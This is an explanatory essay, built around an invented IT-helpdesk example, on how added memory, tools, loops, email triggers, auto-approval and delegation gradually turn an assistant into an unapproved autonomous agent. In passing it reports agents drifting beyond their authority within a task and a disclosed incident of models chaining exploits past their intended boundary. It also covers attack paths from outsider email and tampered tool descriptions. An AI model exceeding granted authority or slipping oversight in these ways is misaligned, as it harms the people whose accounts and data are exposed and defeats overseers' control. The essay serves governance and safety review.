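# Detecting when added memory, tools, loops and delegation turn an AI system into an autonomous agent

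## From language model to agent, one component at a time

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that works toward a goal over several steps and takes actions such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a message. Most current agents use a large language model, the same kind of model that powers chatbots. An agent differs from a chatbot largely in the software around the model, which is easy to extend. An organisation might approve a chatbot that answers staff questions, add a component every few weeks, and end up running an agent that nobody decided to deploy. To notice this in time, the people responsible need to know what each component does.

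### What a language model does alone

A language model completes text. Given the words "the cat sat on the", it will almost certainly continue with "mat", as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. Engineers call the input the prompt and the output the completion. A chatbot works the same way. Software lays out the conversation as a script that stops where the assistant's next line should go, and the model writes that line.

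The model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so the software has to store the whole conversation and send it again each time the user writes. The model also outputs only text. It can write "I have reset your password", but the password doesn't change unless another program acts on those words.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a language model that feeds it inputs, runs its tool calls and stores its state.

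A scaffold can gather emails, chat messages and files into one long prompt for the model, and it turns the model's text into commands that other programs execute. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a bare model's answers about hypothetical situations are therefore weak evidence of how an agent built on that model would behave. They describe their evidence as preliminary. Still, their argument is a reason not to assume that an approval based on tests of the model will remain valid once the scaffold changes.

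### What each component adds

Retrieval supplies text that the model did not learn in training. The scaffold searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt beside the user's question. In the simplest arrangement, it runs the same search procedure every time, with the user's words as the query. According to Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, current models can also write their own search queries. Retrieval can therefore leave some choices to the model.

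A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. To give it memory, the scaffold saves notes, such as a summary of an earlier conversation, and inserts them into later prompts. Text from one task can then influence a different task. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that has permission to diagnose a failed test and saves untrusted tool output as a reusable rule. The rule continues to shape the agent's behaviour long after the test is fixed, and the agent still acts under the permission the user gave before the rule existed.

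A tool is a function the scaffold makes available to the model. Willison's example is a weather lookup. The prompt begins with an instruction, hidden from the user, for the model to end its output with a line in a fixed format whenever an answer requires the weather. The line names the function and the city, and the model generates it like any other text. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the function, and puts the result into a new prompt, from which the model writes its answer. The model has no contact with the weather service. The procedure would be the same for a function that deleted files.

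Tools differ greatly in what they let a system do. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the system. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads and did not observe whether the tools were then called, so the trend is better evidence of what developers install than of what agents do. The study also distinguishes narrow tools, such as one that transfers a cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as one that controls a mouse or browser. A single general tool can allow more actions than many narrow ones.

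A loop lets the model use the result of one step to choose the next. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model.
2. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call.
3. If it returns a request, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
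4. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls in this way, though Willison estimates that a simple loop takes only a few dozen lines of code. The loop matters because it can let the model choose the sequence of steps. Anthropic calls a system an "agent" when the model directs its own process, and a "workflow" when developers fix the path in code. It also notes that developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, because nothing else fixes the length of the run in advance.

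All of this still begins when a person types something, but an event trigger removes that requirement. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, when something happens in a system connected to its agent-building product, a connector sends the agent a message with the details, and the agent acts on it without user input.

Many scaffolds pause before a consequential tool call and ask a person to confirm it. Auto-approval is a setting that lets the system act without a person confirming each action. It adds no tools or data. Some systems drop the check, while others have software do it. In the coding agent Claude Code, a separate classifier examines each tool call and blocks those it rates as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

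A system delegates when it hands part of a task, and some of its own authority, to another model or agent. Delegation can be implemented as just another tool call, with a supervising agent invoking a specialist agent as it would any function. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says this has the advantage of letting developers limit each agent's tools and permissions separately. Zhang and Zhang also warn that the new agent may exercise authority that the user never evaluated.

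### Competence, action space, autonomy and authority

People often describe a system as "more agentic" when they mean one of several different things. Researchers define agency itself in rival ways, but a serviceable meaning is the degree to which a system pursues goals through actions it chooses itself. Four narrower terms are easier to check:

- Competence is what the system can infer or plan.
- Action space is everything the system's tools and permissions let it do.
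- Autonomy is the degree to which the system decides and acts without a human deciding or approving.
- Authority is the effects that the surrounding system permits the AI to cause on someone's behalf.

An imaginary assistant proposes meeting rooms and books them once an employee confirms. If the company swaps in a better model, the assistant finds slots that suit more calendars, and only its competence has changed. If the company instead connects it to the catering system before the catering managers have agreed to accept its orders, the assistant can write and send an order, but the system rejects it. The connection expands the assistant's action space without giving it more authority. If the managers later agree to accept its orders, its authority grows even though the assistant itself has not changed. If the company stops requiring the employee's confirmation, the assistant's autonomy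 increases while the model, the tools and the accepted orders stay the same.

Published examples show the same separations. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs continuously in the background without supervision, giving it a tiny action space and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has a larger action space but less autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes capability from authority using a research agent that can construct a valid request to a stockbroker but is not permitted to place the order. The paper concludes that permissions should be enforced at the point where the action would take effect, because a model may not stay within the role its instructions assign.

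Some sources don't make all four distinctions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts an agent's permissions as part of its action space, and IMDA gives "authority" as another name for action space. Grouping tools and permissions does little harm when a system first goes live, since a team usually grants a tool and the right to use it together. The difference matters later, when the tool stays the same but the owners of another system change what they will accept from it.

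Competence and autonomy are also less independent in practice than in theory. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision but acknowledge that capability may influence it, and a team has more reason to stop supervising a system that seldom fails. This link is a reason to record the two separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a large enterprise's framework, rates an agent's inherent technical capability separately from the autonomy the company permits.

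### The helpdesk assistant

The following example is invented, including the reasons staff give. A company's IT department sets up an assistant that answers staff questions from a manual. An employee types a question, the scaffold places the manual in the prompt, and the model writes an answer. The system stores nothing afterwards and cannot change anything. The head of IT approves this system, version 0, as a question-answering aid. Over the following year, the team makes eight changes.

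| Change | What the team adds | The reason it gives | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search over past tickets | The manual leaves out many of the faults that staff report | Action space (reading only) |
| 2 | Memory that persists between tickets | Staff dislike explaining the same laptop problem twice | Competence |
| 3 | Read access to the staff directory | The right answer often depends on a person's office or department | Action space (reading only) |
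| 4 | A tool that resets passwords and account permissions once a staff member clicks approve | Account problems fill the queue, and a person still approves each action | Action space and authority |
| 5 | A loop that retries until the ticket is resolved | The first fix often fails, and staff have to start again | Autonomy |
| 6 | Auto-approval of those resets and permission changes | Staff approve nearly everything, and tickets wait overnight for a click | Autonomy |
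| 7 | A trigger that starts the assistant on each incoming email | Most staff email the helpdesk and never open the chat window | Autonomy |
| 8 | Handing subtasks to a second assistant that can run scripts | Some repairs need a script, and a separate assistant keeps the first one's tools few | Action space and authority |

Real teams make changes much like these. Microsoft's *Mission 10*, a training lesson of about 45 minutes, adds a trigger to an IT helpdesk agent from earlier lessons so that it starts whenever someone files a support ticket. The lesson lists round-the-clock operation and faster responses among the benefits, and learners paste in instructions that include the words "Work completely autonomously." The agent only sends an acknowledgement email, which is far less than resetting an account. But *Mission 10* also warns that event triggers run on the credentials of whoever built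 the agent, so a team that makes change 7 with such a product could widen the assistant's authority without intending to.

The complaint behind change 6 is also realistic. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, many of them probably by reflex. Anthropic replaced manual approval with an automated check, but the helpdesk team removes it without replacing it.

A case described by IMDA makes change 4 look more questionable. Dayos, a business automation company, built an agent that receives every internal IT request. Before the agent went live, the company scored each type of ticket on how much damage an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It rated password resets as safe to automate, with an audit every two weeks, and put permission changes in the top tier, which the agent does not handle.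 The invented helpdesk team has put both actions into one tool, so when change 6 removes the click for password resets, it also removes it for permission changes.

Each of the eight reasons is sensible, which makes the problem hard to detect. Reviewers looked at each change separately, if at all. The data protection officer looked at changes 1 and 3 and asked what the assistant could read. The security team accepted change 4 because a person would approve every reset. Change 6 removed that approval step, but nobody sent it to the security team because it was a setting and involved no new software. Change 8 connected the assistant to a second one, which another department had already approved for its own purposes.

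Every reviewer compared the new version with the previous one rather than with the approved baseline, meaning the configuration, purpose and limits that a responsible person last approved. In this company, the baseline is still version 0. The cumulative change is the difference between that baseline and the present system. By version 8, an email to the helpdesk address is enough to start a process that alters accounts and runs scripts with no employee taking part, while the company's records still describe a question-answering aid. At some point, called the crossing, the accumulated changes made the system more agentic than the one the head of IT approved. None of the reviewers checked whether the assistant had reached that point.

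## Deciding what counts as a crossing

Researchers would disagree about which of the eight changes turned the helpdesk assistant into an agent, because they do not agree on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace this disagreement back to the 1970s, when the term entered computer science, and find it among leading companies today. OpenAI's definition stresses that a system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's requires the model to direct its own process. The assistant fits Anthropic's definition from change 5, when it starts retrying on its own, but it fits OpenAI's better from change 6, when it stops waiting for a click.

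The main criteria in the literature spread the date more widely still:

| Criterion | What a reviewer looks for | When the assistant meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Any new data source or tool | Change 1 |
| Tools that act | A tool that alters something outside the system | Change 4 |
| Tool loop | The model choosing its next step from the last result | Change 5 |
| Causal adaptation | Different behaviour once the same action has different consequences | Change 5, if the reviewer counts the scaffold as part of the system |
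| Decision autonomy | An action that takes effect without a person deciding on it | Change 6 |
| The human's role | What the user still does during a task | Gradually, with the largest shifts at changes 5 and 6 |
| Deciding when to act | Work that no person asked the assistant to start | Change 7, on a generous reading |

### Tools, goals and loops

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Feng and colleagues build on this definition and count fetching information from a website as an action. By that standard, the assistant began to act at change 1, when it first searched old tickets. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) supports the same starting point. It treats agency as what a system can perceive and affect, so access to more data increases agency even if the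 system cannot change anything.

These definitions are too sensitive for a reviewer, because almost any useful assistant reads something. If only tools that alter something outside the system count, the date of the crossing moves to change 4, which added the tool for passwords and permissions. A reviewer can check this from a list of tools, but the list will not show who decides. At change 4, a staff member still clicks before each reset.

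Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They identify four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
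- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if built to achieve a particular, quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

In their example of a literature review, a person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and compiles the notes, while a more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching and selecting itself. Change 5 moves the helpdesk assistant in the same direction. The instruction to keep trying until the ticket is resolved sets an objective, leaves the method open and makes each attempt depend on the one before. This raises three of the four characteristics, and change 6 raises the fourth, directness of impact. The scheme gives a reviewer a profile of the system, but the reviewer still has to decide how much of each characteristic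 is too much.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* draws a firmer line by saying that the loop distinguishes an agent from a workflow or a single prompt, which again puts the crossing at change 5. But it also notes that chess engines and rule-based automation have such loops. A reviewer therefore learns little from finding a loop until they know which tools it can call. For example, retrying a search of old tickets is very different from retrying a permission change.

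### The causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition doesn't depend on the system's components. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit qualifies, because it would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly but would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

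In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. A mechanical mouse that always turned right would have behaved identically before the change, so we cannot tell from a log of what a system has done whether it meets the definition.

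A similar thought experiment works for the helpdesk. Suppose a fault makes the reset tool lock accounts instead of unlocking them. Version 4 would probably go on proposing resets, unless a note saved from an earlier ticket warned it off. Version 5 reads the result of its first attempt and may try something else. (Running such a test on a real system raises practical problems of its own.)

However, the answer depends on where the reviewer draws the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent by itself, but it is one when combined with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. The language model inside the assistant has fixed parameters, so by itself it resembles the thermostat. The model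 and scaffold together can adapt, because the scaffold feeds results back into the prompt. If the reviewer also includes the IT team, even version 0 counts as an agent, since the team would rewrite a manual that gave bad advice. The sensible boundary is the model, scaffold, tools and memory together, because that is the system the company approves and runs.

Even with the boundary settled, the definition does not account for stakes. An assistant that can only reword its advice after an employee reports that the advice failed may pass the same test as one that can rewrite permissions.

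### What people still decide

Other criteria start with human oversight. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) use the term decision autonomy for a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. They reviewed regulatory definitions, standards from other industries and earlier scales for AI, and found that degrees of autonomy depend on the impact a system's actions could have and the oversight that people retain.

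*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in running IT services, rates a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. A system that selects its own diagnostic queries but can only read has become more capable without gaining authority to write. Under this rule, the assistant's rating stays at reading and answering through change 5. It rises to altering accounts at change 6 and rises again at change 8, when the assistant can have scripts run.

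Oversight is hard to grade. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They suspect the answer depends on which kinds of action require approval.

Feng and colleagues look at the user's role over the whole task, and define five levels:

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
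2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs credentials or wants a consequential action signed off.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but has no other influence.

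*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels and traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

On the scale, change 5 moves the employee from operator to approver, a shift that a list of tools would miss. At version 4, the employee is still an operator, because agents at the lowest level may suggest actions as long as the user approves them first. After change 5, the employee clicks the same button but no longer runs the repair, because the assistant plans it and needs the employee only for that click. Change 6 then takes the employee most of the way to observer.

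Role-based levels have two weaknesses. The first is that the user may not be a person. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI. After change 8, the first assistant is the user of the second, so the second could wait for approval at every step without any person taking part. A reviewer should therefore ask which human approves what. The second weakness is that a person can be assigned a role without performing it. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises organisations for claiming to have a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person does. It adds that rules exempting systems with a human role give organisations a reason to stay vague. Helpdesk staff who approved nearly everything may have been observers in practice before change 6 removed the button.

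### Deciding when to act

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, characterises agentic systems as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and operating in open environments, where no one has supplied a complete model of the task in advance. "Autonomous" here means that the system decides when to act instead of only responding to requests.

The assistant acquires these properties at different times. It becomes persistent at change 2, when it gains memory, and goal-directed at change 5. Its environment opens up gradually as it gains tools and starts reading whatever people send it. According to Foster, current systems are new because they combine all four properties, so the crossing comes at change 7, when the email trigger adds the last one.

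Change 7 may not count as a crossing, because an email is still an external event and a rule written by the IT team starts the assistant each time one arrives. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) describes systems that wait for a request, event or schedule as reactive, however sophisticated their behaviour afterwards. A proactive system would assess whether anything needs doing now, and might wait or do nothing. By that test, none of the eight changes makes the assistant proactive, although Ferreira's minimum for being an agent does not require it. Change 7 still matters to a reviewer because it removes the person who used to open the chat window and start the work.

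### The sceptical view

Some researchers reject the question of when an AI system becomes an agent. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. According to the paper, AI systems receive their purposes from outside, and even the variation in a chatbot's answers comes from random parameters that developers built in. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the people who make or run it adjust it, as they would any other tool.

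In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) applies a similar argument to agents built on language models. Humans define the objectives, constraints and stopping conditions, so what looks like the machine's agency is delegated human agency, and the engineering achievement is better workflow automation. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) similarly describes an "agentic facade" that users find intuitive. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) plays down agentic AI more than it criticizes it, defining it as a way of delivering multi-step AI tools into a realistic business setting.

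Much of this holds for the helpdesk. The IT team chose the goal, wrote the retry rule and switched on auto-approval. Blaming "the assistant's decision" in an incident report would hide who made those choices. Chan and colleagues accept this point about responsibility, and compare the developers and owners of AI systems to employers who are liable for negligent hiring. But they draw the opposite conclusion about agency, arguing that people who assume an AI system can never have agency will not notice when they are giving up their own.

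The disagreement is largely about what "agency" requires. Fenoglio reserves it for participants in human practices of commitment and accountability, and holds that greater capability alone could never make a machine such a participant. Chan and colleagues require only their four characteristics, which a reviewer can look for in any system. Version 8 could therefore count as an agent by Chan and colleagues' criteria but not by Fenoglio's.

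More important for governance, Fenoglio concedes that delegated software can pursue its objective along paths its designers did not anticipate, and faster than people can follow. Fenoglio cites an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026, in which models pursuing a narrow benchmark goal chained together unforeseen exploits and exceeded their intended boundary before human monitors intervened. Fenoglio calls this unsupervised execution and a failure of containment, but someone who called it autonomy would want much the same controls. A company can therefore leave the philosophical question open and base its criterion on what the system can bring about and which person decides before that happens.

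Applied narrowly, this criterion misses changes 2 and 5, because neither memory nor the retry loop adds a new kind of effect or removes an approval. Such changes still matter, according to Foster, because a reviewer can inspect and test a policy that developers fix before launch, but a course of action that the system works out as it runs does not yet exist at the time of review. The reviewer should therefore judge effects by everything the tools and permissions allow, rather than by the steps the team expects the assistant to take.

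### If no single change makes an agent

The IT team might argue in its defense that the assistant is still a tool because each change was small and none of them turned it into an agent. This argument has the same form as an ancient puzzle described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Repeating the step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap.

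Most philosophers who study vagueness think the argument is faulty but disagree about where. On the epistemic theory, a sharp boundary exists, but nobody can know where it is. Under supervaluationism, a rival theory, a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. This fits the helpdesk well. If the system's boundary is drawn around the assistant itself, version 0 is not an agent on any of the criteria above, and version 8 is an agent on nearly all of them, leaving the sceptics aside. It can then be true that the assistant became an agent somewhere along the way, even though no particular change definitely made it one.

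The team's argument also has a simpler flaw: the paradox needs neighbouring steps that differ only slightly, and some of the eight changes are large. Change 6, for example, let the assistant alter every account without a click, when previously it could alter none that way. A careful team could still make the process gradual by introducing auto-approval only at night, then for one office, then for password resets everywhere. Each step would look harmless to a reviewer who compared it with the one before.

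Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary in its exact position, but that does not mean there is no distinction to draw. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* calls this mistaken inference the line-drawing fallacy, and points out that some things are clearly red and others clearly not, even though cases near orange are unclear. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies the puzzle of how many grains make a heap to the specification of AI systems, and warns that unresolved vagueness may lead to arbitrary trade-offs where people lack agreed standards. A company that publishes a reasonable threshold at least holds every team to the same one.

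Adding a grey zone for doubtful cases is of limited help. Borderline cases have borderline cases of their own, as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so someone still has to decide where the zone begins. Endicott (1997) argued in an Oxford thesis that vagueness cannot be eliminated from law either, so a company cannot expect legislation to remove the difficulty.

### Three ways to draw the line

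One option is to set a cut-off on a scale. A company could require fresh approval for any system at the approver level or above. A cut-off is simple to explain and allows comparison across many systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that without gradations, governance may apply identical standards to very different agents, creating needless barriers or dangerous gaps.

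Scales measure different things. The lower levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* depend on whether a system can carry out one automated task or a range of them, while Feng and colleagues' levels depend on the user's role. A system's level on one scale is therefore a poor guide to its level on the other. A cut-off also misses changes in systems that are already above it. The assistant is near the top of the role-based scale by version 7, so adding scripts at change 8 barely affects its rating. A higher level also does not always mean more danger. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs only one approval to generate revenue has similar risks to one that needs none.

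A second option is a list of necessary conditions. Ferreira requires perception, intent, constraint, feedback and some way of weighing what matters in the situation. Under this definition, a system that entirely lacks any one of them is not an agent, however capable it is. Foster's working definition requires memory, among other things, and so excludes a language model that stores nothing between calls. Lists like these exclude simple cases and are useful for classifying systems in research.

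A list works badly as a trigger for review. If the team deleted the assistant's memory from version 7, the assistant would no longer meet Foster's definition, but it would still alter accounts whenever an email arrived. The date of the crossing would also depend on the order of the changes. If the team had made the first seven changes in a different order and added memory last, the assistant would have met the definition only then, long after it had begun changing accounts unsupervised. Ferreira also argues that a system can have a model, memory, tools, planning and a feedback loop and still not behave as an agent, because agency depends on how these parts work together.

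The third option is to compare the present system with the approved baseline. A crossing occurs when the system can cause a kind of effect that the baseline did not allow, or can cause an allowed effect with less human decision than the baseline required. The reviewer doesn't need a definition of an agent, and the order of the changes doesn't affect the result. The helpdesk assistant crosses at change 4, when it first can alter anything, and remains past the line until someone approves it again or removes the tool. The comparison also catches auto-approval that a team introduces office by office, because the baseline stays fixed. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose work partly this way. An outside body would certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy for a given model, set of tools and environment, and a change to any of these could invalidate the certificate.

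This option has faults too. It inherits any mistake in the original approval, so if the head of IT had approved version 6 too hastily, the comparison would find nothing wrong with it. If the record said only "support assistant", nobody could tell whether the approval covered password resets. Two departments with different baselines could run identical assistants, and only one of them would have crossed. The reviewer must also decide which differences count as a new kind of effect. That brings back some vagueness, but it is more manageable because anyone can check whether a person clicks before a permission change.

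Before a system's first approval, when there is no baseline to compare it with, a company could reasonably use a scale to help decide how closely to examine it. After that, comparing the system with its baseline is the better way to detect a crossing.

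## Whether small additions can produce an agent nobody approved

The helpdesk assistant becomes an autonomous agent at change 4, but change 7, the email trigger, exposes the company most, even though it looks less significant. It adds no tool or permission, and if the team had made it first, the assistant would only have used the manual to answer emails. Because it comes after changes 4 and 6, a stranger's email can alter who has access to what.

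The effect of each addition depends on what the system already contains. Eight additions form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, so reviewers could judge each addition correctly on its own and still miss a dangerous combination.

### Following the path from input to effect

A reviewer can draw the system as a graph instead of checking every combination. Each model, memory store, tool, approval step and source of text is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if information or control can pass that way. The reviewer then looks for paths that start at text an outsider can write, end at an effect that matters, and don't pass through a person.

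Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, automated much of this work for agents written in program code. Their software reads the code and identifies each agent's prompt, model, tools and memory, which tools and other agents it can call, and where information can flow. In the resulting graph, an approval step is a separate point. If a tool needs approval, the arrow from the agent goes to the approval step and then to the tool. If a developer switches approval off, the arrow goes straight to the tool, so the graph changes even though the list of tools does not.

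In Wang, Hou and colleagues' worked example, a research agent's own tools only let it search the web, but it can hand work to a second agent that sends email. The graph therefore contains a path from a web page to an outgoing email, and the developer has placed an approval step on that path. When they ran the software on 5,399 real agent programs, Wang, Hou and colleagues found 238 risky paths from untrusted input to a powerful tool.

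A path shows what a program can do, which may be very different from what it usually does. Nobody can tell from the code whether a model will call a given tool, so the software counts every call the model could make. It also covers only programs built on five frameworks and leaves out finished products and agents assembled in low-code tools. A team like the helpdesk's might have to draw its graph by hand.

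Before an outsider can change an account through the helpdesk assistant with no employee involved, three conditions must hold at once:

| Version | Can an outsider's message start the assistant? | Can a tool change accounts? | Does the change take effect without a click? | Is the path open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | No | No | No | No |
| 4 and 5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
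| 7 and 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Up to version 6, outside text reached the model only if an employee entered it, for instance by pasting a supplier's message into a ticket. After change 7, an outsider can send it directly. This helpdesk accepts mail from outside the company because locked-out staff write from their personal accounts. An outsider can pose as one of them, ask for access to a shared folder, and get it if the model accepts the request as plausible.

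The email trigger completes the path only because the team added it last. If they had added auto-approval last, that would have completed the path instead. Removing any one of the three conditions closes the path, which is why some security rules forbid certain combinations of properties rather than any single property.

Change 7 also opens a second path that doesn't depend on changes 4 or 6. The assistant can read old tickets and the staff directory, and it now replies by email, so a stranger who asks for a manager's phone number may receive it. The data protection officer examined what the assistant could read, but only employees could see its answers then.

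*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a close parallel in which one tool reads database records and another posts updates to the code-hosting service GitHub. The vetting policy rejects any tool that both accesses sensitive data and communicates with the outside, but each of these tools does only one, so both pass. The tools can still send sensitive records to an outside service when used one after the other, so the system has to block that sequence as it runs.

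*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for cases where an agent has permission for every tool call in a sequence, but the combined effect of the calls exceeds what anyone intended to authorise. This requires no software flaw, and access controls that check one call at a time will not detect it.

Paths can also open after a company has approved every component. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes suppliers who present a harmless tool description during approval and change it later. Because the model reads tool descriptions as instructions, the altered description can lead it to misuse other tools that the company trusts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out that an agent's authority can also become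 inappropriate while the agent stays the same. If the finance department began using account permissions to decide who may approve payments, the helpdesk's permissions tool would then affect payments too.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a different problem, in which a capable agent exceeds its authority within a single task through steps that each seem reasonable. The agent may read more data than the job needs, use a tool for another purpose, alter records nobody mentioned, or schedule follow-ups to a one-off request. This can happen even if the system hasn't changed since it was approved. The two problems compound each other, because an agent that drifts can do much more damage at version 8 than at version 0.

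### Whether a set of services must become an agent

Researchers were arguing about whether advisory AI would stay advisory long before language models had tools. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who decides whether to take it. The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes this proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but the tool then summarises the result for a person, while the agent carries out the action.

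Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers can keep the calculation separate from the execution. But if a tool and an agent differ by only one replaceable step, a small edit such as Change 6 can turn one into the other.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made a much fuller case that AI does not have to take the form of agents. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a component. He saw an "extraordinarily weak" case for assuming, as many people did, that a system made of highly capable parts would behave as one powerful agent.

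Part of the argument is mathematical. A rational agent in the classic sense acts as if it were maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. There is no standard way to merge several agents' utility functions into one. Game theory also shows that agents who each choose rationally can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. A collection of rational services therefore need not act as if it had a single goal.

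In Drexler's account, services can compete, or one can propose a plan while another criticises it, and a client can consult either one alone. A service that works as a fixed function cannot adapt its behaviour to collude with other services. Drexler also saw little to gain from combining every skill in one autonomous agent, because people want particular results, no single service needs every skill, and engineers can test separate components more easily.

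The helpdesk assistant looks like such a collection, with its search function, directory and reset tool, but none of these parts competes with another or checks its work. One model calls them all in one loop, solely to resolve the ticket. Drexler's argument depends heavily on the parts being independent, and the scaffold removes that independence. Drexler was also arguing about superintelligent systems with open-ended goals. A company can end up with software that alters accounts unsupervised without building such a system, so the head of IT would have a problem even if Drexler were entirely right.

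In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler acknowledges that no clear line separates agents from non-agents. He warns that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour and calls for more study of how to avoid it.

Gwern argues that competition will push people to turn tools into agents whether or not they need to. The economic part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a human accounts for half the time a decision takes, making the software infinitely fast only doubles the overall speed. The helpdesk would be a more extreme case if the assistant worked out a repair in two minutes and the request then waited eight hours for a person to click. A model ten times faster would save less than two minutes, while removing the click would save eight hours. As the AI improves, the human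 accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the case for removing the human looks stronger.

Human checks may also stop improving the results. Gwern recounts that in chess contests between human-computer teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. By around 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by their opponents' human players.

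Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses which data to examine, which software to use and how long to compute can learn and reason more efficiently. An agent can also match any tool by choosing not to act, if it has enough experience to learn when acting does not help. This argument is less relevant to the helpdesk, whose team wanted shorter queues and had not considered making the model more intelligent.

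Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a very capable tool, asked for the best plan to achieve a goal, may recommend turning itself into an agent because it is one of the most effective resources available. Several readers objected that this depends on the design, and that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Another reader asked how to keep people from making a tool more agentic when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time." That question fits the helpdesk better than Armstrong's argument does, because the idea of auto-approval came from staff who were tired of waiting overnight, not from the assistant.

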